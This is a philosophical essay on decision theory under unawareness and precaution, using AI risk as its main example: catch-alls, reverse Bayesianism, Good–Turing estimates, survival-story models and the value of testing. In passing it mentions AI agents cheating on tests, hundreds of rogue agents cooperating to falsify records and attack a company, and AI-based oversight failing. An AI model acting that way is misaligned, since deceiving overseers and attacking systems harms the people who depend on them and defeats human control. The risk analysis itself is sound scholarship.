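The usual rule for learning is no help. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, revise them by conditionalisation. On learning E, a person replaces her probability for H with

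P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

Bayesian updating only moves probability among possibilities a person has already considered. If a possibility C has probability 0, then P(C and E) is 0 for any evidence E, so no evidence can raise the probability of C. If a roulette ball lands in the 00 and the gambler has never heard of that pocket, she would have to divide by the probability of an event that is not on her list.

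In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), a book on the philosophy of limited awareness, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson say that a list of possibilities can grow by expansion, which adds a missing case, or by refinement, which splits an existing one. Their example is a tenant who wonders whether to buy a flat because her rent may go up. When she realises that her landlord might sell, she expands her list. When she hears that interest rates might rise, she refines it by splitting the cases in which she buys into those with higher rates and those without. Cooperation among hundreds of agents was a refinement for anyone who had already listed "AI agents attack a company", because it is one version of such an attack.

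Santoli and Siebenbrunner claim to prove that no amount of effort could complete the list of possibilities. They assume that one of the events that occur is so bad that nobody can imagine a worse one, and that for every event that occurs, a worse one also occurs. It follows that an event nobody can imagine occurs. The proof is valid, but the second assumption requires an endless series of ever greater disasters, and it is hard to see what would come after human extinction. Past risks that people discovered late are better evidence that today's lists are incomplete.

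### The catch-all

The simplest way to fix an incomplete list is to add a catch-all item, "something else". The list then covers every case by definition, and a newly discovered possibility can take its probability from the catch-all instead of from the other items. This works for the engineers at the factory with a steady rate of new failures, because they have a record of past failures and know roughly what a broken machine costs.

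Without a record, the trouble starts as soon as any evidence arrives. Suppose an AI agent sends messages that it was not supposed to send. Its developers give a probability of 0.6 to a software fault, 0.3 to an attempt to cheat on a test, and 0.1 to something else. They then read the messages, and judge that text like this would have a probability of 0.2 if the cause were a fault and 0.1 if it were cheating. To update the catch-all, they also need x, the probability of such text if the cause is something they have not thought of:

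P(something else | messages) = 0.1x / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1x).

If x is 0.01, the probability of the catch-all drops below 1 per cent. If x is 0.9, it rises to 37.5 per cent. The developers cannot say which value is right, because "something else" does not describe a mechanism that would let them predict any messages. The value of x also affects the causes they did list. The probability of a software fault is 79 per cent when x is 0.01 and 50 per cent when x is 0.9.

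Evidence can still roughly support the catch-all. If the messages would be a one-in-a-million coincidence under every listed cause, the developers should suspect that their list is incomplete, unless they think an unlisted cause would make the messages just as unlikely.

The catch-all also has no definite utility. "Something else" could be a nuisance, a catastrophe or an unexpected benefit. At a probability of 1 per cent, a loss of $10 million adds $100,000 to the expected loss, while a loss of $100 billion adds $1 billion. If two plans are equally exposed to the catch-all, it cancels out of the comparison. But people rarely know whether they are, and some philosophers conclude that unawareness leaves us with no guidance about the long term.

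In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all such as "none of the above" even makes sense to the person using it. The phrase means everything in some total set apart from the listed items, so to understand it she would need to grasp the total set, which includes possibilities she cannot describe. They admit that this objection may prove too much, because people have opinions about plenty of things they cannot spell out. So they allow a person to use a catch-all, but are not convinced that rationality requires her to have one. This seems logically right to me, but a planner who leaves out the catch-all will tend to forget that her list may be incomplete.

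### Keeping the old ratios

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for adjusting probabilities once somebody has discovered a new possibility. They called it "reverse Bayesianism". The discovery should leave the ratios between the old possibilities unchanged. If A and B are two old possibilities that exclude each other, P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it, then

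P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B).

Suppose an analyst thinks an AI system's odd behaviour comes either from bad training data, with probability 0.6, or from a programming error, with probability 0.4. A colleague suggests that someone may have tampered with the system, and the analyst gives this a probability of 0.1. She multiplies the old figures by 0.9 and gets 0.54 and 0.36, so bad data is still one and a half times as likely as a programming error. If she later rules out tampering, she divides by 0.9 and returns to 0.6 and 0.4, so the rule for adding a possibility is conditionalisation in reverse.

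The rule saves work because, if two plans would turn out equally well in the event of tampering, the one that was better before the colleague spoke is still better afterwards. But the analyst had to choose the 0.1 for tampering herself. If she had chosen 0.5, the other two probabilities would have been 0.3 and 0.2, which have the same ratio. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that the rule does not fully determine the new probabilities, and they propose a further assumption to narrow them down.

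Steele and Stefánsson accept the rule in simple cases but reject it as a general requirement of rationality. They argue that it fails whenever the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. For example, someone sees their partner, who had claimed to be working late, enter their best friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party. This suggestion makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, so the ratio between those two old possibilities changes without anyone being irrational. Physicists' beliefs about the speed of light changed in the same way after Einstein introduced special relativity, which earlier physicists had never considered.

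Refinement can also change the ratios. In another of their examples, a person going to the cinema does not know whether the film will be a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to her that the film's language could be simple or difficult. She believes the cinema's owner prefers simple films, and she associates simple language with thrillers. Suppose she had thought the genres equally likely, and now gives simple language a probability of 0.8. If she expects 70 per cent of simple films and 30 per cent of difficult ones to be thrillers, her probability for a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. She now considers a thriller about 1.6 times as likely as a comedy, although she has not added a genre to her list.

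A defender of the rule can split such episodes into two steps. The person first adds the new possibility and keeps her ratios, then changes the ratios in a separate act of learning. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the two steps that she could learn from. Roussos (2024) divides the process differently in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, which responds to counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. He argues that we need a theory of how the list changes before we can ask how to extend the probabilities to the new list.

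Other researchers have loosened the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to eliminate some old possibilities as well as add new ones. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) generalises the rule in a related way, with the original as the special case where the discovery eliminates nothing. Schipper (2025) describes a person who is slightly unsure of her original probabilities and may abandon them for a different set when she becomes aware of something new. These versions fit more of the ways sensible people change their minds, but they give less guidance, because a person who may discard her old probabilities no longer has to preserve their ratios.

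The objection matters for AI because discoveries about AI are often evidence about older worries. An official might have estimated, before July 2026, how likely a company's staff would be to notice a group of rogue agents within a day. On learning that hundreds of agents can help one another and falsify records, she should lower that estimate. If she kept the old ratio between the probabilities that staff would and would not notice, she would be ignoring the most useful part of what she learned.

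### Estimating the unseen from the seen

Reverse Bayesianism applies after a discovery, but a planner also wants to know how likely the next discovery is. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, whose work Steele and Stefánsson cite, set the probability of the catch-all according to a person's past experience of limited awareness. The Good–Turing formula gives statisticians a precise way to do something similar. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

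The chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about n₁/N, where N is the number of incidents on record and n₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once. For example, if 24 kinds occur exactly once among 200 incidents, the chance is about 24/200, or 12 per cent.

If you pull one of the 200 reports out of the pile at random, the chance that its kind is missing from the other 199 is 24 in 200, because 24 kinds occurred exactly once. The next incident should relate to the whole pile in nearly the same way as that report relates to the other 199, so the chance that it is of a new kind is also about 12 per cent. The analyst does not have to describe the missing kinds or know how many there are. The result is only an estimate, and it would have been 9 per cent if 18 kinds had occurred once, or 15 per cent if 30 had.

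This is a catch-all with a number based on data, and it can be combined with reverse Bayesianism. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) considers a person who samples objects one at a time and sometimes draws a kind she has never seen. Under the ratio rule, discovering a new kind doesn't change her relative probabilities for the kinds she already knew.

The argument about the pile assumes that the incidents are independent draws from a fixed source, in which each kind of incident keeps the same probability. AI developers change the source every time they release a model with new abilities. Two hundred incidents with last year's models are a sample of what those models do, and a new model may produce far more new kinds of incident than that sample suggests. Similarly, a butterfly collector who moves from Malaysia to Brazil should expect far more new species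 than her old notes suggest.

AI incidents are not independent either, because thousands of copies of a model share the same flaws and may influence one another. Suppose one of the 200 incidents was an attack by 700 agents. An analyst who counts each agent separately has 899 incidents, and her estimate falls from 12 per cent to less than 3 per cent, although the events are the same.

The estimate also depends on how the analyst sorts incidents into kinds. It will be 100 per cent if the analyst treats every incident as unique, and zero if they file them all under "AI misbehaviour". The data also exclude any incident that nobody notices.

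Even with perfect data, the 12 per cent would not measure severity. The next new kind of incident could be a chatbot's embarrassing mistake or an attack that kills thousands of people. The data can never include an existential catastrophe.

### Putting a number on unknown existential risks

Some writers have nevertheless estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from a source that nobody has identified. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance from "unforeseen" human-made risks at about 1 in 30 over the next hundred years, with a separate figure of 1 in 50 for other human-made risks. Both figures are his own judgements rather than calculations from data.

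Michael Dickens argues in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (2020) that unknown risks may be larger than almost all the known ones. Starting from Ord's estimates, he observes that the most recently discovered dangers tend to look the worst. Ord himself imagines asking the scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the following century. They would have missed most of the ones in his book. The table lists some of Ord's estimates beside the dates he gives for them.

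| Risk | When people could have listed it | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | A danger throughout history | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Nuclear war | After the discovery of fission in 1938 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unaligned AI | Serious discussion from the 1950s | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | After the first genetic engineering in the 1960s | 1 in 30 |
| Climate change | Proposed in 1896, widely recognised as a risk in the 1980s | 1 in 1,000 |
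| Unforeseen human-made risks | Not yet | 1 in 30 |

Dickens reasons that if technology keeps producing worse dangers, future inventions may bring risks greater than any on the list. Existing technology might also be able to cause a catastrophe in ways nobody has noticed. For example, the United States had nuclear weapons in 1945, but scientists did not think of nuclear winter until 1982–83.

The trend is less clear than Dickens suggests. Natural risks are at the bottom of Ord's ranking, but among human-made risks, the date of recognition does not predict Ord's estimate. Climate change was the last to be widely recognized, yet he gives it a hundredth of the probability he gives AI, which scientists were discussing thirty years earlier. Dickens's other way of sorting the risks fits better, because Ord gives higher estimates to risks that depend on future technology than to those that are already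 possible. Both comparisons rest on a handful of one person's opinions.

Dickens also discusses another explanation for the pattern, which is that people may overestimate any danger they know little about. Asteroids would seem a plausible cause of human extinction if we did not know that humanity had survived for 2,000 centuries without such an impact. We have no comparable record for engineered pandemics or advanced AI. Dickens is not persuaded, because modern technology makes most of history a poor guide and because the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. Those are good reasons to take nuclear war seriously, but they do not show that unknown risks are larger than known ones. Estimates for new technologies would be high whether the technologies were dangerous or people merely knew little about them.

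Dickens says he is no more than 50 per cent confident in his argument. The counterargument he finds most persuasive is that superintelligent AI may matter more than any unknown risk, because it could take control of the future away from humanity, or remove the other dangers if it were friendly. Ord's main reason for not choosing a higher figure was that he expects people to make greater efforts against existential risk by the time new dangers emerge.

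It is also possible that few risks are unknown at the level of Ord's categories. Stefan Schubert made this point in a comment on Dickens's essay, and added that AI could still cause a catastrophe in unfamiliar ways. Similarly, someone who feared in 1950 that nuclear war could end humanity had identified the right category, even though she did not know that it could happen through nuclear winter. Dickens tried to list every category himself and gave up after about a dozen, including a worldwide loss of the motivation to reproduce.

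The only other numerical estimate Dickens found was by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, who in 2015 gave "unknown consequences" a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Ord's 1 in 30 is about 33 times as high. The two estimates differ less in where they rank unknown risks among other risks than in size. Pamlin and Armstrong's figure is ten times their highest figure for any other specific risk except AI, which they put at 0 to 10 per cent.

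### Survival stories

Another way to estimate the risk from AI is to list the ways in which humanity might survive it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) do this in *AI Survival Stories*, where they describe four:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
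- **Oversight.** People can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy humanity.

They treat the stories as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes have to line up before anything can get through. AI destroys humanity only if all four layers fail. If T, C, A and O stand for the success of each layer, the probability of destruction is

P(D) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | neither T nor C) × P(not O | none of T, C and A).

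"Destruction" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to control their own lives. The table shows Cappelen and his co-authors' calculations for people with different opinions about the layers. Each layer's figure is its chance of success if the layers before it have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
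|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each layer. Multiplying the layers compounds the disagreement, so they differ by a factor of more than 6,500 on the probability of destruction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that all four stories face serious challenges and that strong optimism is therefore unjustified. The risk is hard to dismiss from the more moderate positions.

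Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the uncertainty in such estimates is structural, so better figures for the four layers would not remove it. Among other things, Grossi criticises the moderate optimist's habit of assigning 50 per cent to anything she knows nothing about. People will probably use AI to supervise AI, and those methods work only if the supervising AI is aligned. If half of the possible oversight methods are of this kind, oversight has a 25 per cent chance of succeeding when alignment fails, instead of 50. Describing the layers in more detail has then raised her probability of destruction from 6.25 to 9.375 per cent, although she knows no more than before.

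Grossi then considers survival stories that nobody has thought of. Cappelen and his co-authors mention that one could add a catch-all, "other survival stories", to the model. If the moderate optimist gives it a 50 per cent chance, the probability of destruction halves to 3.125 per cent. But if the catch-all contains four separate stories, each with a 50 per cent chance, the probability falls to 0.39 per cent. Nobody knows how many stories it contains, so Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving it a probability or even a range. He thinks the same is probably true of the probability of destruction, unless it is stated as conditional on the catch-all.

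This goes too far. Destruction requires all the listed layers to fail, so it cannot be more probable than their joint failure. Someone who accepts the moderate optimist's four figures therefore has an upper bound of 6.25 per cent on the probability of destruction, however many unlisted stories there are, but she has no lower bound. The upper bound is only as reliable as the four figures, and Grossi's argument about oversight is a strong reason to doubt them.

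The same arithmetic counts against the suggestion that unlisted stories might support strong optimism. Humanity would need a 99.84 per cent chance of surviving in some unlisted way, after all four listed ways had failed, to bring the risk down from 6.25 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne see no obvious reason why further complications would support strong optimism, and on these figures they are right.

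Grossi also objects that the layers affect one another. Suppose an alarming accident leads governments to try to ban advanced AI, and research loses its funding. If a powerful system emerges anyway, people may understand it less well than if no ban had been attempted, and oversight is more likely to fail. He compares this with nuclear power, where the reaction to accidents may have slowed the development of safer reactors. The formula can accommodate the effect, because its figure for oversight is already conditional on the ban having failed. But the person estimating that figure has to think of the effect first, and unlisted layers could interact with the listed ones in ways she cannot anticipate.

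### What can be inferred about an unlisted risk

People can expect to discover new possibilities without knowing what they will be. Steele and Stefánsson defend this claim in *Beyond Uncertainty* against the view that it is incoherent, and observe that people seem to learn when such discoveries are likely. In one of their examples, a conservationist in 1920s Australia is deciding whether to release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, or to keep digging up the cactus by hand. She considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but it does not occur to her that it might also eat native plants. The real moth eradicated the cactus, but some other species that Australians introduced to control pests turned out badly.

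A conservationist who knew about those other cases should expect releasing a new species to have more outcomes missing from her list than digging would. She would also know that workers can stop digging but can't recall a released moth. She could not infer that the moth would eat native plants, or how much damage it would do.

Similarly, an unlisted harm is more likely from a new type of AI system that millions of people use at once than from a familiar one in limited use. The probability of an unlisted existential catastrophe is much harder to estimate, because past surprises show that lists are incomplete but not how bad the missing items are. The evidence does not settle whether Ord's 1 in 30 or Pamlin and Armstrong's 1 in 1,000 is closer to the truth. For some decisions this does not matter, since a safeguard that is worth its cost at 1 in 1,000 is also worth it at 1 in 30.

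## The argument for paying to know more before deciding

For many decisions, the best choice depends on where in a disputed range of probabilities the truth lies. It may then be worth paying to find out more first. The argument for doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The decision may cause grave and irreversible harm.
2. The evidence leaves the likelihood of that harm open.
3. An inquiry can narrow the gap before someone has to decide.
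4. The price of the inquiry is proportionate.
5. So the inquiry should come first.

The launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 came close to meeting all four premises. The philosopher Huw Price recounts in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the crew had no means of escape. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets' seals warned that freezing weather could make the seals fail, and argued for a delay. One NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April to launch. NASA launched anyway, the seals failed, and all seven crew members died.

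The premises describe a situation, but the conclusion is about what somebody ought to do, so the argument also needs a principle that connects them. Munthe and the philosopher of science Daniel Steel offer different principles.

### Munthe's requirement of precaution

*Precaution and Ethics* (Munthe, 2017) begins by distinguishing two ways of being irresponsible. People are reckless if they expose others to a risk without a good enough reason, and negligent if they do so on poor information. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend is reckless, while one who never checks her brakes is negligent. Paying to know more remedies negligence but not recklessness, because someone can study a danger thoroughly and then expose others to it for a trivial gain.

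In *The Price of Precaution*, a set of lecture slides that uses AI as one of its three main examples, Munthe describes a principle he calls the requirement of precaution. If an activity may produce great harm, society has a reason to make sure that nobody undertakes it "unless it has been shown not to impose too serious risks". The wording leaves open how likely a harm must be before it "may" happen, how bad "great" is, and what counts as having "shown" something. The reason is also not absolute, because a principle that banned every activity with a possible grave outcome would ban everything, including doing nothing.

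On the first of these gaps, Price suggests that the worse the possible damage, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. He proposes the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. By that standard, almost any danger experts have described would qualify for investigation. But a danger that deserves attention may not justify an expensive inquiry.

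Munthe calls this the price of precaution, and it has three parts. The direct costs are the money, time and effort spent on the precaution. The indirect costs are the risks the precaution itself creates. The opportunity costs are the benefits people delay or give up while they wait. For a company that postpones releasing an AI model in order to test it, the direct costs include researchers' time and computing power. The indirect costs can be serious. For example, the attack on Hugging Face began during a test of the models' hacking skills. The opportunity costs include whatever the model would have done for its users in the meantime.

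Munthe illustrates the problem with a genetically modified crop that would need none of the toxins and artificial fertilisers farmers use now. Scientists think there is a serious chance that it would eventually alter the ecosystem and do great harm to people and animals. Each year of further study prolongs the damage from existing farming, and researchers could always refine the evidence a little more. Munthe thinks that waiting for complete proof would be "moral lunacy", but that planting the crop everywhere without any precautions would be just as preposterous, so a responsible amount of precaution lies somewhere in between.

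### Steel's epistemic precaution and proportionality

The precautionary principle is a family of rules in environmental law and policy for dealing with uncertain threats. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel builds his theory around the similar idea that people should not fail to act against a grave environmental danger just because the science is unsettled.

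Governments often allowed companies to go on selling a dangerous substance until scientists had proved that it caused harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that, in the case of asbestos and lung disease, the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. This is an objection to leaving people exposed during the research, not to the research itself. A company that keeps an AI system off the market while it investigates can follow the Rio Declaration and still pay to know more.

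Steel's *epistemic precaution* concerns how much evidence people should demand. It can be a mistake to accept that a technology is safe or to reject that claim, and Steel argues that the seriousness of each mistake can legitimately affect how much evidence scientists require. Hospitals and courts already work this way. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

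Any specific version of the principle also has to combine a type of harm, a level of evidence and a recommended precaution, which may be further study. Steel requires the precaution to be *proportional*, and he divides this into two conditions:

- **Consistency.** The same version of the principle must not also recommend against the precaution.
- **Efficiency.** Among the precautions that pass the first condition, people should prefer the less costly.

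A rule that banned anything that might do irreversible harm could easily fail the consistency condition when applied to AI. Munthe notes that people may need AI to prevent other extreme risks. If so, a ban on AI might also do irreversible harm, and the rule would forbid the ban. A rule that recommended a six-month study would be less likely to fail the condition, though it still could if the delay were dangerous enough.

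The efficiency condition is easy to accept but settles little. If two laboratories offer the same test for $1 million and $2 million, a company should choose the cheaper one, but the condition does not determine whether it should buy one test, twenty or none. Munthe (2015) rightly makes this criticism of Steel in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*. Steel's conditions limit which precautions a given version of the principle can justify, but they do not show which version to adopt.

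Steel's theory might also count the same harm too many times. *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that he applies precaution to the science, the choice of a decision rule and the decision itself. Suppose researchers estimate that a system has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, but report 1 per cent to be careful. If officials then give the disaster twice its normal weight, it counts four times as much as the original estimate warrants. Researchers could avoid this by reporting their best estimate and leaving the extra caution to the officials.

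### Responsibility or the historical record

Steel and Munthe both think people should care about the quality of their evidence, but for different reasons. Steel appeals to history, comparing the many cases in which a lack of precaution led to severe harm with the relatively few in which excessive precaution prevented or delayed a useful technology.

The comparison is some evidence that societies have taken too little care, but the harm from too little caution is easier to see than the harm from too much. Doctors can count the people who fell ill after working with asbestos, while nobody can easily count those who died because a regulator's caution discouraged someone from inventing a drug. Munthe also objects that applying the precautionary principle might not have improved matters. More fundamentally, he argues that historical cases do not show that anyone acted wrongly unless we already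 have a standard for how much care people owed.

Munthe therefore treats better evidence as a moral reason in its own right, as part of acting responsibly. This is useful for transformative AI, which has no close historical precedent, because a company that releases a powerful system without studying it can be negligent even if no earlier technology caused a similar disaster. It can be negligent even if the release goes well, just as a driver who didn't check the brakes can be negligent even if they arrive safely.

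But this moral reason does not determine how much testing is enough. Two people can agree that a company must not be negligent and still disagree over whether it should test for a week or a year. The historical record could help them decide, because it includes cases in which a certain amount of testing was or was not sufficient. Munthe thinks ethical foundations would strengthen Steel's theory rather than replace it.

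### One deployment or all of them

The argument considers a single decision, but decisions about AI come in long series. In a reply to *AI Survival Stories*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that the precautionary principle can give opposite results depending on how many decisions a person considers together. Each new system may add too little risk to justify precaution, even though all the systems together add enough.

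For example, suppose a regulator investigates anything with at least a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. It would not investigate a system with a 0.5 per cent chance. If companies deploy 100 such systems and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. Vredenburgh argues that the principle does not determine which scope is right. She doubts that politicians will choose the wider one, given their short-term thinking about climate change.

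Expected value is less sensitive to scope, because the expected gains and losses of separate deployments add up. But Vredenburgh is also concerned with risks that accumulate, a category she takes from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. As AI spreads through banks, armies and governments, it may make them more dependent on one another and less able to withstand a shock. In that case, the danger of one more system depends on the systems already in use, so nobody can work it out by studying the new system alone.

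Vredenburgh compares this to the financial system, where banks gradually reduced their cash reserves without a visible crisis until they reached a tipping point. Central banks now run stress tests to see how banks would cope with sudden shocks, and she thinks people need similar methods for AI. Munthe makes a related complaint about genetically modified crops in the European Union, where regulators assess one product at a time and nobody examines the overall effect of growing a family of similar crops. A government could likewise pay for excellent tests of every AI model and still miss a danger that comes from all of them together.

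### What a test is worth

Decision theorists have a standard method for working out how much to pay for an inquiry. The value of information is the gain in expected value from deciding after the inquiry instead of before it. Suppose a company gains 10 by deploying an AI system if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it is dangerous, while not deploying is worth 0. If the probability of danger is 0.5 per cent, deploying is worth

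0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95.

Now suppose that a test catches 80 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. The company could run it and deploy only if the system passes. It would then gain 10 in nine-tenths of the safe cases and lose 1,000 in one-fifth of the dangerous ones:

0.995 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.005 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 7.955.

The test is worth the difference, 3.005, so the company should buy it only if the full price of precaution is lower. If running the test costs 1, the risks it creates cost 0.5, and the delay costs 1, the total is 2.5 and the test is worth buying. If the delay costs 2 instead, the total is 3.5, which is more than the test is worth.

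A flagged system has about a 3.9 per cent chance of being dangerous. It is probably safe, but deploying it is worthwhile only if that chance is below 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent. The flag therefore changes the decision from deploying to not deploying, and the test has value only because it can do that. The table shows how the same test performs at other probabilities.

| Probability of danger before the test | Chance of danger if the system passes | Chance of danger if the test flags it | Best decision | Value of the test |
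|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.002% | 0.08% | Deploy either way | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.11% | 3.9% | Deploy only if it passes | 3.0 |
| 1% | 0.22% | 7.5% | Deploy only if it passes | 6.9 |
| 5% | 1.2% | 29.6% | Do not deploy either way | 0 |

If the probability of danger before testing were 0.01 per cent, the company would deploy even a flagged system, and at 5 per cent it would reject even one that passed. The test is just as accurate in those cases, but no result would change the decision. The test has value only if the probability before testing is between about 0.12 and 4.3 per cent.

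Raising the stakes can make a very good test worth paying for but a mediocre one worthless, because the mediocre test can no longer change the decision. If a dangerous system would cost 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the company should not deploy at a 0.5 per cent chance of danger, even if the system passes. A test with the same rate of false alarms would have to catch more than 99.8 per cent of dangerous systems to change that decision.

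### Why Munthe calls the method inert or arbitrary

The calculation began with an exact probability, which we don't have under epistemic indeterminacy. In a note to *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe dismisses the value-of-information approach as mostly "inert or arbitrary". He says its most developed versions may identify knowledge gaps that would make no difference if closed, but they leave most of the others unresolved.

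Suppose the evidence is compatible with any probability of danger from 0.01 to 5 per cent. The test could then be worth anywhere from nothing to 6.9. A cautious official who considers only the worst probability in the range would never deploy, even after a pass, while a bold one who considers only the best would always deploy, even after a flag. Since the result wouldn't change either official's decision, neither would pay anything for the test, even though it would be valuable at many of the probabilities in between.

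The officials could pick a single figure from the range, but then the result depends on how they pick it. The ordinary average of the two ends is about 2.5 per cent, which makes the test worth 3.8. The geometric mean, which is equally far from both ends in ratio, is about 0.22 per cent and makes it worth 0.8. If the test costs 2, they should buy it if they use the ordinary average but not if they use the geometric mean. Nothing in the evidence favours either method, so the choice is arbitrary.

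The method also takes as given how much each outcome matters. Munthe thinks there is a case for giving harms more weight than benefits of the same size. If the company in the example counts every harm double, a 0.5 per cent chance of danger is just enough to stop it deploying without a test. The test is then worth almost 7 instead of 3. Whether to count harms double is an ethical question that the company cannot answer by gathering more evidence about the AI system.

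Munthe's criticism is fair, but "mostly inert" understates the method's usefulness. Even without a fixed probability, the calculation shows that the test is never worth more than about 6.9 to a company that gives harms their ordinary weight. It also identifies the probabilities at which more evidence could change the decision. Both results are useful before commissioning research, even if they do not show exactly how much to spend.

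### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

A company may also learn something by waiting. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the chance of learning more is an additional reason to postpone an irreversible decision. For example, a government that may learn more about a forest's value has a reason to preserve it for now, because it can still build there next year but cannot easily restore the forest after building. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of keeping this choice open "quasi-option value".

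Suppose that over two years an AI system would earn 5 a year if it is safe and do 500 of damage a year if it is dangerous. The probability of danger is again 0.5 per cent, and after one year everyone will learn for certain which kind it is, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

| Plan | If the company can withdraw the system | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 7.45 | 4.95 |
| Wait a year, then deploy only if it is safe | 4.975 | 4.975 |
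| Never deploy | 0 | 0 |

If the company can withdraw the system, it should deploy now, because it can stop the damage after the first year. If it can't, waiting is slightly better. A company that ignored what it would learn by waiting would deploy now, because deploying now is worth 4.95 and deploying blindly a year later is worth only 2.475. Learning the truth before deploying adds 2.5, the quasi-option value, which raises the value of waiting to 4.975.

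The table also shows that the ability to withdraw the system is worth 2.475, the difference in value between the best plans in the two columns. Munthe warns that reversibility can be expensive, because people may have to monitor a technology for years and keep the means of intervention ready. Reversibility also tends to be harder when a technology has wide and lasting effects on a complex system. A company can easily switch off its own chatbot, but it may not be able to retrieve a model that thousands of people have copied.

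Waiting does not guarantee that the evidence will arrive. If people can learn about the system only by using it, a company that waits a year loses the first year's benefit and learns nothing more. Waiting can also remove options, for instance if a disease that AI could have helped to stop spreads in the meantime. "Irreversible" is also vague. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Steel treats irreversibility as a "red flag" but in practice uses the word for damage that takes a long time to recover from, without making clear how long is too long.

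### When free information seems worth refusing

In 1967, I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for a person who maximises expected value and updates by conditionalisation. It raises the expected value if the information might change what she does.

The proof compares two averages. Someone who decides without looking must choose a single action to cover every possible result, so the best she can get is the highest average value that any one action offers. Someone who looks first can choose the best action for each result, and the average value of those choices can never be lower. In the earlier example, the company that tests can still deploy a system that passes, but it avoids the average loss from deploying a flagged one.

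Under Good's theorem, a particular piece of information can still turn out badly. For example, a false alarm can stop a company from deploying a safe system, even though buying the test was sensible. The theorem applies only to information that is free in every respect. Hearing from a friend how a novel ends costs no money, but it spoils the book.

More importantly for indeterminacy, the theorem assumes a single probability for each outcome. It can fail when a person has a set of probabilities instead, as Bradley and Steele explain in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016). (Katie Steele, who co-wrote *Beyond Uncertainty*, is not Daniel Steel.) In their example, two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins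 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

Before learning which urn the coin selected, the person knows that the chance of black is exactly one-half, so the expected value of the bet is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If she learns it is urn X, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because X might contain any number of black marbles, and the expected value could be anything from −1 to 3. The same happens if she learns it is urn Y. Philosophers call this widening of the probabilities *dilation*.

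Suppose she always picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. She would accept the bet before learning about the urn and refuse it afterwards. Because she can foresee this, she values learning at 0 and staying ignorant at 1, so she would pay up to 1 to stay ignorant. Bradley and Steele regard this as irrational.

They also describe her as a committee. Mrs Black believes all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White believes they are all in Y. Each would want the information if they could decide alone how to bet. But both know the committee will refuse the bet once one member expects to lose, so they agree it is better not to find out. A panel of regulators could be in a similar position. Each regulator might be confident of using a study of AI well, but expect it to leave the panel deadlocked.

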